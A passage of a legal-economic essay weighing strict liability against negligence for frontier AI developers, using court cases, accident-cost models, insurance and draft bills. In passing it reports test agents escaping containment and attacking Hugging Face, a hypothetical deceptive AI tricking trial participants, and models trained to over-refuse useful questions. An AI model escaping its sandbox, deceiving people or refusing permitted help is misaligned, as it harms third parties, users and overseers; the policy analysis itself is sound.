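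The evidence would have been much the same in a negligence trial, though. Tesla had let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and the plaintiffs argued that its system for checking that drivers were watching the road was inadequate. Before trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find the design defective on either ground, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury agreed with both theories, but the jury did not state this in its verdict. Jurors could assess both theories by considering where Tesla allowed people to use Autopilot and how it kept them alert, without an explanation of why the neural network failed to stop the car.

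The judge later refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Landes, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*). *Benavides* is good evidence that an ordinary jury can reach a defensible view about the precautions around an AI system. It is weaker evidence for negligence, because the main claim was of a kind that supporters of strict liability would like to see more often.

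### The first rulings about AI developers

The closest thing to a judicial finding on a frontier developer's care came in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court and lost in May 2025, before trial. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the judge found that OpenAI had "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT." The judge based this on OpenAI's "industry-leading efforts" to reduce invented answers and its repeated warnings to users.

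Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. The judge replied that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence," according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done.

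This is almost exactly the response that Weil predicts when a plaintiff challenges the decision to release a model. It also shows how a court can decide a case without a settled standard of care. The judge did not have to work out how many errors a careful company would tolerate, because Walters had the burden of proof and produced nothing to compare OpenAI with. Praising a company for leading its industry comes close to treating custom as the test, which Hand refused to do in *The T.J. Hooper*. Still, this is one decision by a state trial judge, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and the case concerned a false statement that a journalist didn't publish, which is far less serious than a death.

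The cases about deaths have not got that far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit in which a judge allowed product claims against a chatbot company, settled in January 2026. It ended before any ruling on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). The judge's 2025 ruling addressed what kind of claim plaintiffs can bring, not what a careful chatbot company does.

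*Raine v. OpenAI* is more likely to produce an answer. Adam Raine killed himself at 16 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms forbid using it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). It also says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (ThePrint, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*).

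Jurors could take that number to mean that a safeguard worked as well as a safeguard can, or that OpenAI's system detected a suicidal teenager 100 times and continued the conversation. A lawyer will certainly describe it the second way. OpenAI's other defense, that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and the model passed, would require a jury to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. As in the MER/29 case, the most useful evidence would be what the company's tests showed and what people there did about the results.

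In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve similar suits, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Grouped suits often end in a single settlement. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother, Courthouse News reported, but that decision was about overlap with a state case. OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees that OpenAI had no duty, no jury in that case will consider whether the company took reasonable care.

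On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and largely the same text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares many of the claims to those that Meta had recently settled. These suits, too, could end in large payments without anyone defining reasonable care. As far as is known, no jury had decided by early December 2026 whether a frontier developer had taken reasonable care.

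### Henderson's defense and Choi's stages

Henderson opposes strict liability for all AI because AI activities vary too much for one rule. A treadmill with AI, for example, is much less dangerous than a demolition robot. Henderson also argues that existing rules will work better than critics expect, and that no current theory of tort law could justify a separate system of strict liability just for AI harms.

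The first point is right about AI in general but weaker against a rule limited to frontier developers. A campaigner can ignore treadmills and ask only about companies training the most capable models. Henderson could answer that a single frontier model has many different uses. A strict liability rule could deal with that by applying only to certain harms, much as the old aviation statutes applied strict liability to harm to people on the ground but required passengers to prove negligence.

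Aviation is also a problem for the third point. For decades, an airline that dropped wreckage on a house faced a stricter liability rule than a trucking company that drove into one. The American Law Institute explained the difference by saying that even careful operators could not yet control planes well enough. Supporters of strict liability would have to show the same about frontier models, and the repeated escapes from OpenAI's tests are only part of the evidence they would need.

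On the second point, the record supports Henderson more, with one large qualification that Henderson's argument already contains. Henderson wants field-specific legislation for AI activities that could cause a catastrophe, and would leave many harms that involve no tort to insurance. That is roughly what happened with nuclear power. But frontier developers are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, so Henderson and the supporters of strict liability may disagree less about them than about everybody else. They differ mainly over what should happen until Congress acts, which could take a long time.

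Choi is often listed among supporters of a professional standard for AI developers, but the 2024 article is more hesitant. Choi thinks the law should treat an occupation like medicine when its members have to rely on judgment, when bad outcomes are hard to avoid, and when society depends on the service. In Choi's view, software development meets these conditions, but AI development did not clearly meet them in 2024. Society did not yet depend on it, so there was less reason to worry that liability would reduce the supply. Choi also expected building a neural network to become more uniform than writing ordinary software, because much of the discretion is confined to early choices, such as the learning algorithm and the data.

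Choi therefore recommends changing the rule over time:

- For now, courts would apply strict liability, because AI is a newcomer that society can still do without.
- Once AI is part of ordinary life, they would move away from it. Where experts still disagree and have to use their discretion, a jury would ask only whether the developer departed from customary practice.
- Where experts come to agree on basic standards, courts would apply ordinary reasonable care.

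Aviation followed roughly the order Choi proposes, so the proposal has some precedent. Boilers and cars did not, and their victims bore the losses of the early years, when nobody could say what careful engineering was. Choi's order would put those losses on the industry.

The two things Choi is waiting for, dependence on AI and expert agreement on how to test its safety, may not arrive together. Businesses, schools and hospitals have been building AI into their daily work since 2024, but safety experts still disagree about testing. If dependence comes first, Choi's scheme would move frontier developers from strict liability to customary practice, with only a few companies to set the custom. That is the most lenient of the three rules, and it would take effect just as the models became powerful. The order was safer for planes, because federal regulation and accident reports came before the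 courts relaxed the rule.

Someone also has to decide when strict liability should end. A judge deciding whether a field has matured must assess how much its experts agree, which is the kind of judgment strict liability was supposed to spare the courts. After fifty years of flying under strict liability, the American Law Institute and the Washington Supreme Court disagreed about whether it should still apply to aviation. A legislature could at least write an end date into a strict liability statute, and would then have to decide, using the accident record, whether to renew it.

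## What mistaken standards and a charge for residual risk do to a developer's incentives

Choi's timetable would make developers pay for the losses they cause while experts still disagree about careful practice. Supporters of strict liability also expect it to make developers more careful than negligence would. According to Premise 3, courts' mistakes distort developers' precautions, and economists have a simple model of when that happens.

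A developer spends x dollars on care. A disaster that does L dollars of harm then happens with probability p(x), which falls as the developer spends more. Somebody has to bear both the cost of care and the expected harm, so society is best off when

x + p(x)L

is as small as possible. Shavell compared strict liability and negligence with a more general version of this model in 1980, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out in almost this form.

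Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its care, x, and the expected harm, p(x)L, so the level of care that minimizes its own expected cost is also the best one for society. The court only has to determine how much harm the developer caused. Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard pays only x. If the court sets the standard at the best level of care, the developer will choose that level, because it would be liable for the whole loss if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more. But the court has to calculate the best level and find out what the developer did.

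Suppose the harm would be $1 billion and the developer can choose among four safety programs. The figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.4% | 4 | 18 |

The $10 million program is the best choice because spending another $4 million would prevent only $2 million of expected harm. Strict liability leads the developer to choose it, and so does negligence if the developer knows that a court will require exactly that program. The remaining $6 million of expected harm is the residual risk. Charging the developer for it doesn't lead to more care here, but it could affect how many models the developer builds, just as such a charge affects the truck driver's choice of route.

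### When the developer cannot predict the standard

A frontier developer doesn't know what a jury will require. Suppose it thinks a jury is equally likely to accept the $5 million program or to demand the $14 million one. If it spends $5 million, it has a 50% chance of being liable for any disaster, so its expected cost is $5 million plus half of $15 million. The table gives the expected cost of each program at these odds and if the developer thinks the stricter standard is 70% likely. The last column gives the cost under strict liability when victims can prove only half the time that the model caused their harm.

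| Spending on care | Negligence, 50% chance that the standard is 14 | Negligence, 70% chance that the standard is 14 | Strict liability, causation proved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 14.2 | 13 |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

If the developer sees a 50% chance that the court will apply the stricter standard, it picks the $5 million program, which leaves a 1.5% chance of disaster instead of 0.6%. If it sees a 70% chance, it picks the $14 million program, which costs more than it is worth. It chooses correctly only if it puts the chance between about 56% and 67%.

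Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) describes two opposing incentives. A careless developer may escape liability, so it doesn't get the full benefit of reducing harm. Moving from $5 million to $10 million of care prevents $9 million of expected harm, but with even odds of liability it saves the developer only $4.5 million. But extra care also improves the developer's chance of paying nothing. Starting from a 70% chance of liability, moving from $10 million to $14 million of care prevents only $2 million of expected harm but saves the developer $4.2 million of expected liability.

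In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell concluded that mistakes in opposite directions need not cancel out, even if courts are right on average. According to Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, the usual result is excessive care unless decision-makers' views vary a great deal, as they probably do with frontier AI. Hindsight bias makes courts more likely to find developers liable, while the burden of proof makes them less likely to. So premise 3 is right that unpredictable courts distort precautions, but nobody can say with any confidence whether developers would take too much care or too little. Schwartz also found almost no evidence of how often courts err or how potential defendants respond.

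The excessive care depends on making a careless defendant pay for the whole accident, including harm that reasonable care would not have prevented, as in Calfee and Craswell's main case. Marcel Kahan argued that courts should not charge for that harm. In his example, a cricket club builds a ten-foot fence and a court wrongly says it should have built an eleven-foot one. If a ball flies over at twenty feet, the club should owe nothing, because an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped it. The club would pay only for balls that passed between ten and eleven feet, and by assumption those do less harm than the extra foot would cost, so it keeps the ten-foot fence.

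The same reasoning would prevent the excessive care in the example. A developer that spent $10 million when the court demanded $14 million would be liable for only $2 million of expected harm, so it would stay at $10 million even if it were certain of the stricter standard. But with even odds between the two standards, it would still choose the $5 million program, because Kahan's rule doesn't change the chance of escaping liability.

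Kahan's rule is harder to apply to AI accidents than to cricket balls, because a court can see how high a ball flew but may have no way to tell whether another $4 million of testing would have prevented a particular disaster. Schwartz notes that when the question is this hard, courts often ignore it and hold a careless defendant liable for the whole loss. Ramakrishnan adds that judges tend to be lenient about proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. A developer therefore probably has to plan to pay the whole loss.

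For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to stop a hacking test after an alarm, Schwartz describes a separate line of research in which courts' mistakes in either direction reduce compliance. If a company might be found careless even after stopping the test, and might be cleared even if it continues, stopping does less to protect it from liability.

### What strict liability needs to get right

Strict liability avoids the problem of an unpredictable standard of care because it doesn't use one, but victims must still prove that the model caused their harm. If they can do so only half the time, the developer expects to pay for half the damage and again picks the $5 million program. This is a realistic worry, because victims of misuse may not know that a model was involved.

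When victims have trouble proving causation, negligence can preserve a developer's incentives better than strict liability, provided the court sets the right standard of care. A developer that knows the standard is $10 million can spend that much and owe nothing. Spending only $5 million would cost it $12.5 million on average in precautions and damages, even if half of its victims could never prove their case. In this example, the developer chooses the $10 million program under negligence as long as victims can prove causation more than a third of the time. Under strict liability, they must succeed more than about 56% of the time. If courts are bad at judging both causation and care, the developer takes too little care under either rule.

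Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for victims who can't prove their case. If a defendant pays only half the time, the court should double what it pays, which restores the $10 million choice in the example. Under negligence, doubling the damages can move the developer from too little care to too much. This happens when it thinks the two standards are equally likely, because the $14 million program then seems worth its cost as protection against liability. Calfee and Craswell found that the right multiplier under an uncertain standard is smaller, and sometimes less than one.

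Strict liability also relies on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose its engineers believe that each program leaves only half the danger it really does. They will get the figures in the last column of the table and choose $5 million, this time because they are too optimistic. A negligence standard set correctly at $10 million would prevent this, since even by their own figures they would save money by meeting it. So premise 5 has to mean that the developer's estimate is reasonably accurate, as well as better informed than a jury's. But companies competing to release a model first have a motive to believe that it is safe.

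### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. For example, if a beginner used programming skills learned from a model to empty somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, the developer would owe the victim under a general rule of strict liability, even though the model taught thousands of other students a useful trade.

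The effect would be clearest in decisions about what a model should answer. Suppose many people ask about the safe dose of a common medicine. The average answer earns the developer 1 cent, gives users and their families 50 cents of benefit, and causes 5 cents of expected harm, because a few people use the information to hurt themselves. Answering is clearly worthwhile for society, but under strict liability the developer loses 4 cents each time, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a jury should find that answering was reasonable, so the developer can afford to let the model answer.

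In principle, users who gain 50 cents from an answer could pay 5 cents more for it, and the developer would then provide it. Shavell's 1980 article relies on this kind of adjustment in its analysis of firms that sell to the public, where the price of a product rises to cover the accidents it causes. The adjustment works badly for a chatbot sold by monthly subscription, because refusing one question costs the company almost nothing, and it doesn't work at all for benefits to people who aren't customers.

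Shavell and Weil reply that the government should subsidize those benefits and leave the developer to pay for the harm. Weil adds that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and that letting developers avoid paying for accidents is a poorly aimed way of rewarding them. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't change the developer's decision about whether to answer a particular question. With a $100 million grant, the developer would still lose 4 cents on every answer about medicine. Only a payment for each useful answer would help, and a government agency would need great expertise to decide which answers deserved one. Ramakrishnan is right, and no legislature is likely to attempt such payments soon.

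The objection depends, however, on juries being able to tell a reasonable answer from a careless one, which supporters of strict liability deny. In the example, if juries would wrongly blame the developer for more than one in five of the injuries, the developer would lose money by answering, so it would refuse under negligence too. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistakes and legal costs can make developers too cautious under either rule. The early dismissals he favors would avoid some mistaken verdicts but also leave some victims of carelessness uncompensated.

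The objection is also much weaker for accidents like the Hugging Face breach. Charging OpenAI for the damage its escaped agents did would give it a reason to contain its tests better, but no reason to make its public chatbot less helpful. Stronger containment might delay useful models, which would hurt outsiders, but less than refusing millions of ordinary questions would.

### Harm larger than the company

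A company can lose only what it owns, so strict liability makes a developer weigh all of L only if it could pay L. Economists call a defendant that can't pay for all the harm it caused "judgment proof," and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes this problem for both individuals and firms. Negligence has an advantage here, because a company that meets the standard keeps everything it owns, which can be worth the cost of meeting it.

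In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion risks causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2% without a safety plan, 1% with a basic plan that costs $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced plan that costs $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive plan that costs $200 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant reason to adopt the advanced and comprehensive plans, depending on how well courts reward the reductions in risk.

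The arithmetic supports only part of that. In the table, the developer can lose at most $5 billion, and amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Cost to society, including expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if the court requires the advanced plan | Developer's cost if the court requires the comprehensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
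| Basic | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Society should want the comprehensive plan. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic plan. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced plan if it is sure that a court would accept it. That choice halves the chance of catastrophe and is worth about $1 billion to everyone else. If the developer isn't sure, it chooses the advanced plan only if it thinks a jury would clear it more than 60% of the time.

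But a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would not accept the advanced plan. Upgrading to the comprehensive plan costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a developer that buys anything less is negligent. The developer would not buy the comprehensive plan whatever the court ruled, because the plan costs $200 million and the developer's expected loss without any plan is only $100 million. It would instead ignore the standard, buy the basic plan and risk bankruptcy, as it would under strict liability. In this example, negligence improves the developer's choice only if the court is more lenient than it should be.

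For a richer company, negligence has a limited advantage. With the same plans and a correct standard, a developer would choose the comprehensive plan under negligence if it had more than about $30 billion to lose, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's later paper, *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also complicates the general rule by arguing that negligence can lead firms with limited assets to take less care than strict liability would.

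Ramakrishnan's argument works better when precautions reduce the size of a disaster but not its probability. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release a model in a safer way, with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way, with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, if the safer release would certainly satisfy a jury, the company would give up as much as $5 billion of profit to be protected. That is far less than the $40 billion the safer release is worth to the public, but it is better than nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could tell executives that good safety practices might save the company.

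Weil's proposed punitive damages would charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might trick 100 people into taking a dangerous drug, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using such a deceptive system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages to each victim's award, charging the company the $2 billion in a case where it may be able to pay.

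Shavell's formula suggests that even this would be too little, because the company pays the $2 billion only if a smaller accident happens first and leads to a successful suit. If that happened one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to create the right incentive, and an award that large could bankrupt the company. Weil acknowledges that the proposal works poorly if small accidents rarely come before large ones.

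Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a system closer to the nuclear one, with strict but limited liability for frontier developers in catastrophes and near-catastrophes, and compulsory insurance. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but it affects incentives the way a shortage of assets does. With a $5 billion cap, even a very rich developer in Ramakrishnan's example would choose the basic plan unless an insurer or regulator insisted on more. Weil rejects the nuclear model for this reason, arguing that nobody yet knows how to write rules that would keep highly capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

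Under any liability rule, a developer that expects one lawsuit to bankrupt it also has little left to lose, and may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence might reduce this danger, because the company is less certain to lose the suit and would look worse to the jury if it behaved recklessly in the meantime. He concludes that harms on this scale require regulation in advance, whichever liability rule applies. The calculation for the $5 billion company supports this conclusion, because only a legal requirement would get it to buy the comprehensive plan.

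### What a developer chooses to find out

Strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to a developer, because it may be all a victim needs. Ramakrishnan's example is the choice between publishing a model's weights and running the model on the company's own servers. The servers can keep logs that connect a cyberattack to the model. If attackers run a published copy on their own machines, victims may never find out which model the attackers used.

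Suppose a $1 billion attack has a 0.6% chance of happening if the developer keeps the model on its servers, where logs would allow victims to prove the connection to the model 80% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment is $4.8 million. If it publishes the weights, the chance of an attack rises to 1%, but victims can prove the connection only 20% of the time, so the expected payment falls to $2 million and strict liability rewards the more dangerous choice. Under negligence, the developer would pay nothing for keeping the model on its servers if a jury would consider that careful, and its expected payment for publishing the weights would be $2 million if the jury would consider that careless.

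The Hugging Face breach tested a developer's incentive to investigate its own systems, since OpenAI itself connected the intrusion to its agents. Under strict liability, a company in that position would know that it would have to pay if it found the connection. Under negligence, it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, so it would have slightly less reason to avoid looking. The difference is small, because a company that learns its agents have attacked someone will expect a lawsuit and bad publicity under either rule.

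A legislature could reduce the problem without giving up strict liability by requiring developers to keep logs and telling courts to presume causation when the logs are missing. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, or that don't hire independent investigators, although he doubts that such measures would be enough.

Strict liability gives developers a better incentive to research new precautions. Suppose that $2 million of research would find a way to cut the risk under the $10 million program from 0.6% to 0.2%, preventing $4 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would do the research because it saves twice what it costs. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the standard saves nothing from the research, and once the new method is known, a jury may expect the company to use it. Weil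 makes this one of the main arguments for strict liability. Shavell cites research and development as an example of something courts find hard to include in a standard of care.

Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability has a worse effect on evidence in one respect and negligence in another. For frontier AI, the research incentive seems more important for accidents that developers can't hide, such as a model hacking a company from the developer's own network. The incentive to avoid evidence matters more for misuse, where the evidence usually leads to a criminal and not to the developer.

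### Who insures the residual risk

Developers charged for residual risk would want to insure it. Shavell explains that insurance need not weaken their incentives if the insurer can see how careful each developer is, because the premium will then equal the expected harm. The developer in the first example would pay a $6 million premium if it spent $10 million on care, and a $15 million premium if it spent $5 million, so the $10 million program would still be cheapest. If the insurer can't see how careful developers are and charges them all the same premium, a fully insured developer saves money by spending nothing on care. The insurer will expect this and either charge $30 million or refuse to cover the whole loss.

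Weil would make insurance compulsory for models with dangerous abilities, with more coverage required for more dangerous ones. A developer could not release such a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that compulsory insurance in general tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

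The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers often don't know which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things. Catastrophes are even harder to insure. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points out that insurers set premiums from a stable record of past losses, which a new and fast-moving technology doesn't have, and that one AI catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer could pay.

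Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think these worries will prove exaggerated. Existing liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning them, and Abraham and Sharkey expect policies written specifically for AI to grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, from a tiny market to $16.6 billion. This forecast is reasonable for ordinary harms, such as bad advice or a faulty transaction, which happen often enough to give insurers data, but it is less informative about a $200 billion AI disaster, which has never happened.

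Even where liability insurance is available, it may be an expensive way to help victims. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) objects that the usual case for strict liability leaves out the insurance people already have. If a chatbot's bad advice puts someone in the hospital, a health insurer may already cover the bill. Under strict liability, the developer also insures against that bill and passes the cost on in its prices, so the public pays two premiums for the same injury. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could make AI safer and still leave people worse off, if the extra cost of insurance exceeded the gain in safety.

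Shavell's figures on the cost of lawsuits strengthen Geistfeld's objection. Several estimates suggest the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive, much more than ordinary insurance does. Strict liability should produce more claims, but each would be simpler because nobody has to argue about care, so it isn't clear whether it costs more to run than negligence. The objection is strong for minor injuries to insured customers, particularly if juries would have judged the developer's care correctly.

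The objection is weaker for strangers, who may have no insurance that covers the loss and who pay for the developer's insurance only if they also buy its products. A small firm, for instance, might have no policy that covers an AI agent emptying its bank account. The objection is also weak when a negligence rule would have led the developer to choose the wrong safety program. In the first example, moving from the $5 million program to the $10 million one saves society $4 million, which is enough to pay for some duplicated insurance.

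An insurer setting a premium for a frontier developer has to estimate p(x), as a jury applying the Hand formula does. Unlike the jury, it can demand to inspect the company before any accident, refuse coverage if the results are poor, and change the premium every year as models change. It also loses its own money if its estimate is too low, although a large enough disaster could leave it as judgment proof as the developer.

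## What courts must still decide under strict liability

A judge must make a similar estimate before applying strict liability to a frontier developer. No American court appears to have classified AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, and a judge who followed the *Restatement (Third)* would first have to find that the risk stays high despite reasonable care. Premise 4 is therefore only partly true. Strict liability spares the court from deciding whether a particular developer was careful, but the judge must first estimate how far reasonable care can reduce the risk.

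Suppose monitoring leaves the company with a 1% chance of a $100 million disaster, and testing on isolated machines would remove that risk for another $3 million. If reasonable care requires only monitoring, the 1% chance remains, and a judge might call the testing abnormally dangerous. If reasonable care also requires isolated machines, almost no risk remains, and the plaintiff has to prove negligence. To choose between these definitions, the judge must decide whether isolation is worth $3 million, which again means applying the Hand formula.

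A judge can skip that calculation if the danger stays high at every plausible level of care. A court can conclude that blasting throws rock, for example, without settling exactly how a careful crew lays its charges. The evidence on frontier AI is more mixed. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 would count against strict liability, at least until the models became more capable. The September escape from OpenAI's tests, after the company had upgraded its security, would count in favor of it.

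### A tank car and a gasoline trailer

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading economic analyst of law, explained when a negligence rule is good enough. In 1979 American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, by rail from Louisiana to New Jersey. The chemical gushed from the tank car at a yard just south of Chicago, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours. The state made the railroad decontaminate the site, which cost about $981,000. The railroad sued Cyanamid, and the trial judge held the company strictly liable.

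Posner's court reversed the decision. Acrylonitrile does not eat through the valves of a properly maintained tank car, so carelessness must have caused the leak. Posner saw no reason to doubt that negligence liability was "perfectly adequate" to prevent such spills. He thought strict liability was for accidents that care can't prevent, where the useful response is to move the activity elsewhere or do less of it.

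This reasoning would help OpenAI in a suit over the July breach. The company reported that the setup of its public product can make such attacks far rarer, and that its current monitors would have caught the agents before the break-in. A plaintiff would use both statements to prove negligence, but OpenAI could use them to argue that ordinary care controls the danger and that strict liability is unnecessary. Plaintiffs may argue negligence and strict liability in the same suit, but stronger evidence that a simple precaution would have worked weakens their claim that no precaution would have.

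The strongest precedent for strict liability is *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, which Washington's supreme court decided in 1972. A gasoline trailer broke away from a truck and landed on the road below, where Carol House drove into the spilled gasoline and died in the explosion. A jury cleared the driver and the trucking company. The supreme court reversed and imposed strict liability, partly because a gasoline explosion tends to destroy the evidence that would show whether anyone was careless. Posner distinguished the case on that ground, since the acrylonitrile leak had not destroyed any evidence.

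An AI accident will rarely destroy evidence this way. The training records, test results and internal messages that show how carefully a company worked are usually stored far from the accident, and METR could still count roughly 700 attacking agents after the July breach. But an agent that takes control of a company's systems could delete the logs, which would bring the case close to *Siegler*. Courts may also never see the records of what a published model did when criminals ran it on their own machines, though that missing evidence mostly concerns causation, which a victim has to prove under strict liability too.

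### Naming the activity

Posner also observed that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous. In *Indiana Harbor Belt*, the activity was shipping acrylonitrile by rail through populated areas. A judge in an AI case would also have to choose how to describe the activity, and the choice could decide the case. "Training frontier models" covers a great deal of harmless work. "Running hacking tests on a network with a route to the internet" sounds far more dangerous, but a plaintiff would call that route to the internet careless. A judge who includes a missing precaution in the description has already decided what care requires.

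The condition that the activity not be one of common usage raises a similar difficulty. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build such models. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match Anthropic's newest hacking abilities within 18 months.

A plaintiff could answer that only a few companies train frontier models, however many people use them. That may not be enough, because the American Law Institute's comments on the rule treat electric wires and gas mains as common usage even where one company runs them all, on the ground that they reach most people's homes. Chatbots also reach most homes, but a laboratory's internal hacking tests don't, so the rule might cover the July breach and exclude a suit over a chatbot.

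### What a statute settles

A legislature can remove the whole inquiry by declaring that a kind of AI development is subject to strict liability. Legislators still have to believe that the risk is high, but they don't have to establish it from one plaintiff's evidence, and they can amend the law when the technology changes.

Politicians of both parties have moved in this direction since the July breach. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A bill by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it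 easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Courts would have to apply the boundaries a statute sets, and Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw sensible ones around dangerous abilities. He compares a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that finds them only in simple code. If the first is abnormally dangerous, he sees no clear point at which to stop applying that label. The models differ in how much harm they are likely to cause and therefore in how good a reason a company needs for releasing them, both of which juries in negligence cases already weigh.

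The argument is strong against having judges draw the line one lawsuit at a time, but weaker against having a legislature draw it. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is useful even though driving at 66 is hardly more dangerous, because drivers know the limit and police can measure their speed.

### Three ways to draw the line

The best-developed proposals differ on which models, harms and victims a strict rule should cover. For Rhode Island, the table describes the House version of the bill that Weil helped design, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of Congress, one of them a Republican. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

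| Proposal | Models | Harm | What a court may have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Whether harm from published weights was reasonably foreseeable |
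| Rhode Island bill of 2025 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some versions of them | Injury to people who were not using the model, from conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it | Whether the model behaved as a careful person would, and what its user could have anticipated |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Unintended actions against third parties | Whose intentions count |

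A threshold of 10^26 operations (the number of arithmetic steps in training) is easy to apply because a company can count its operations, though the number looks arbitrary. But it measures size rather than danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing, so the threshold can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. The Future of Life Institute adds the condition that the model must be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. This would rarely be a hard scientific question in court, because nobody could sue under the bill until the model had caused one.

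Rhode Island legislators later proposed a bill without a threshold. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one by training it further on additional data, which would include many small companies and universities. Both bills stalled in committee. A Senate committee held the original for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), and BillTrack50 records that a committee did the same with its successor a year later.

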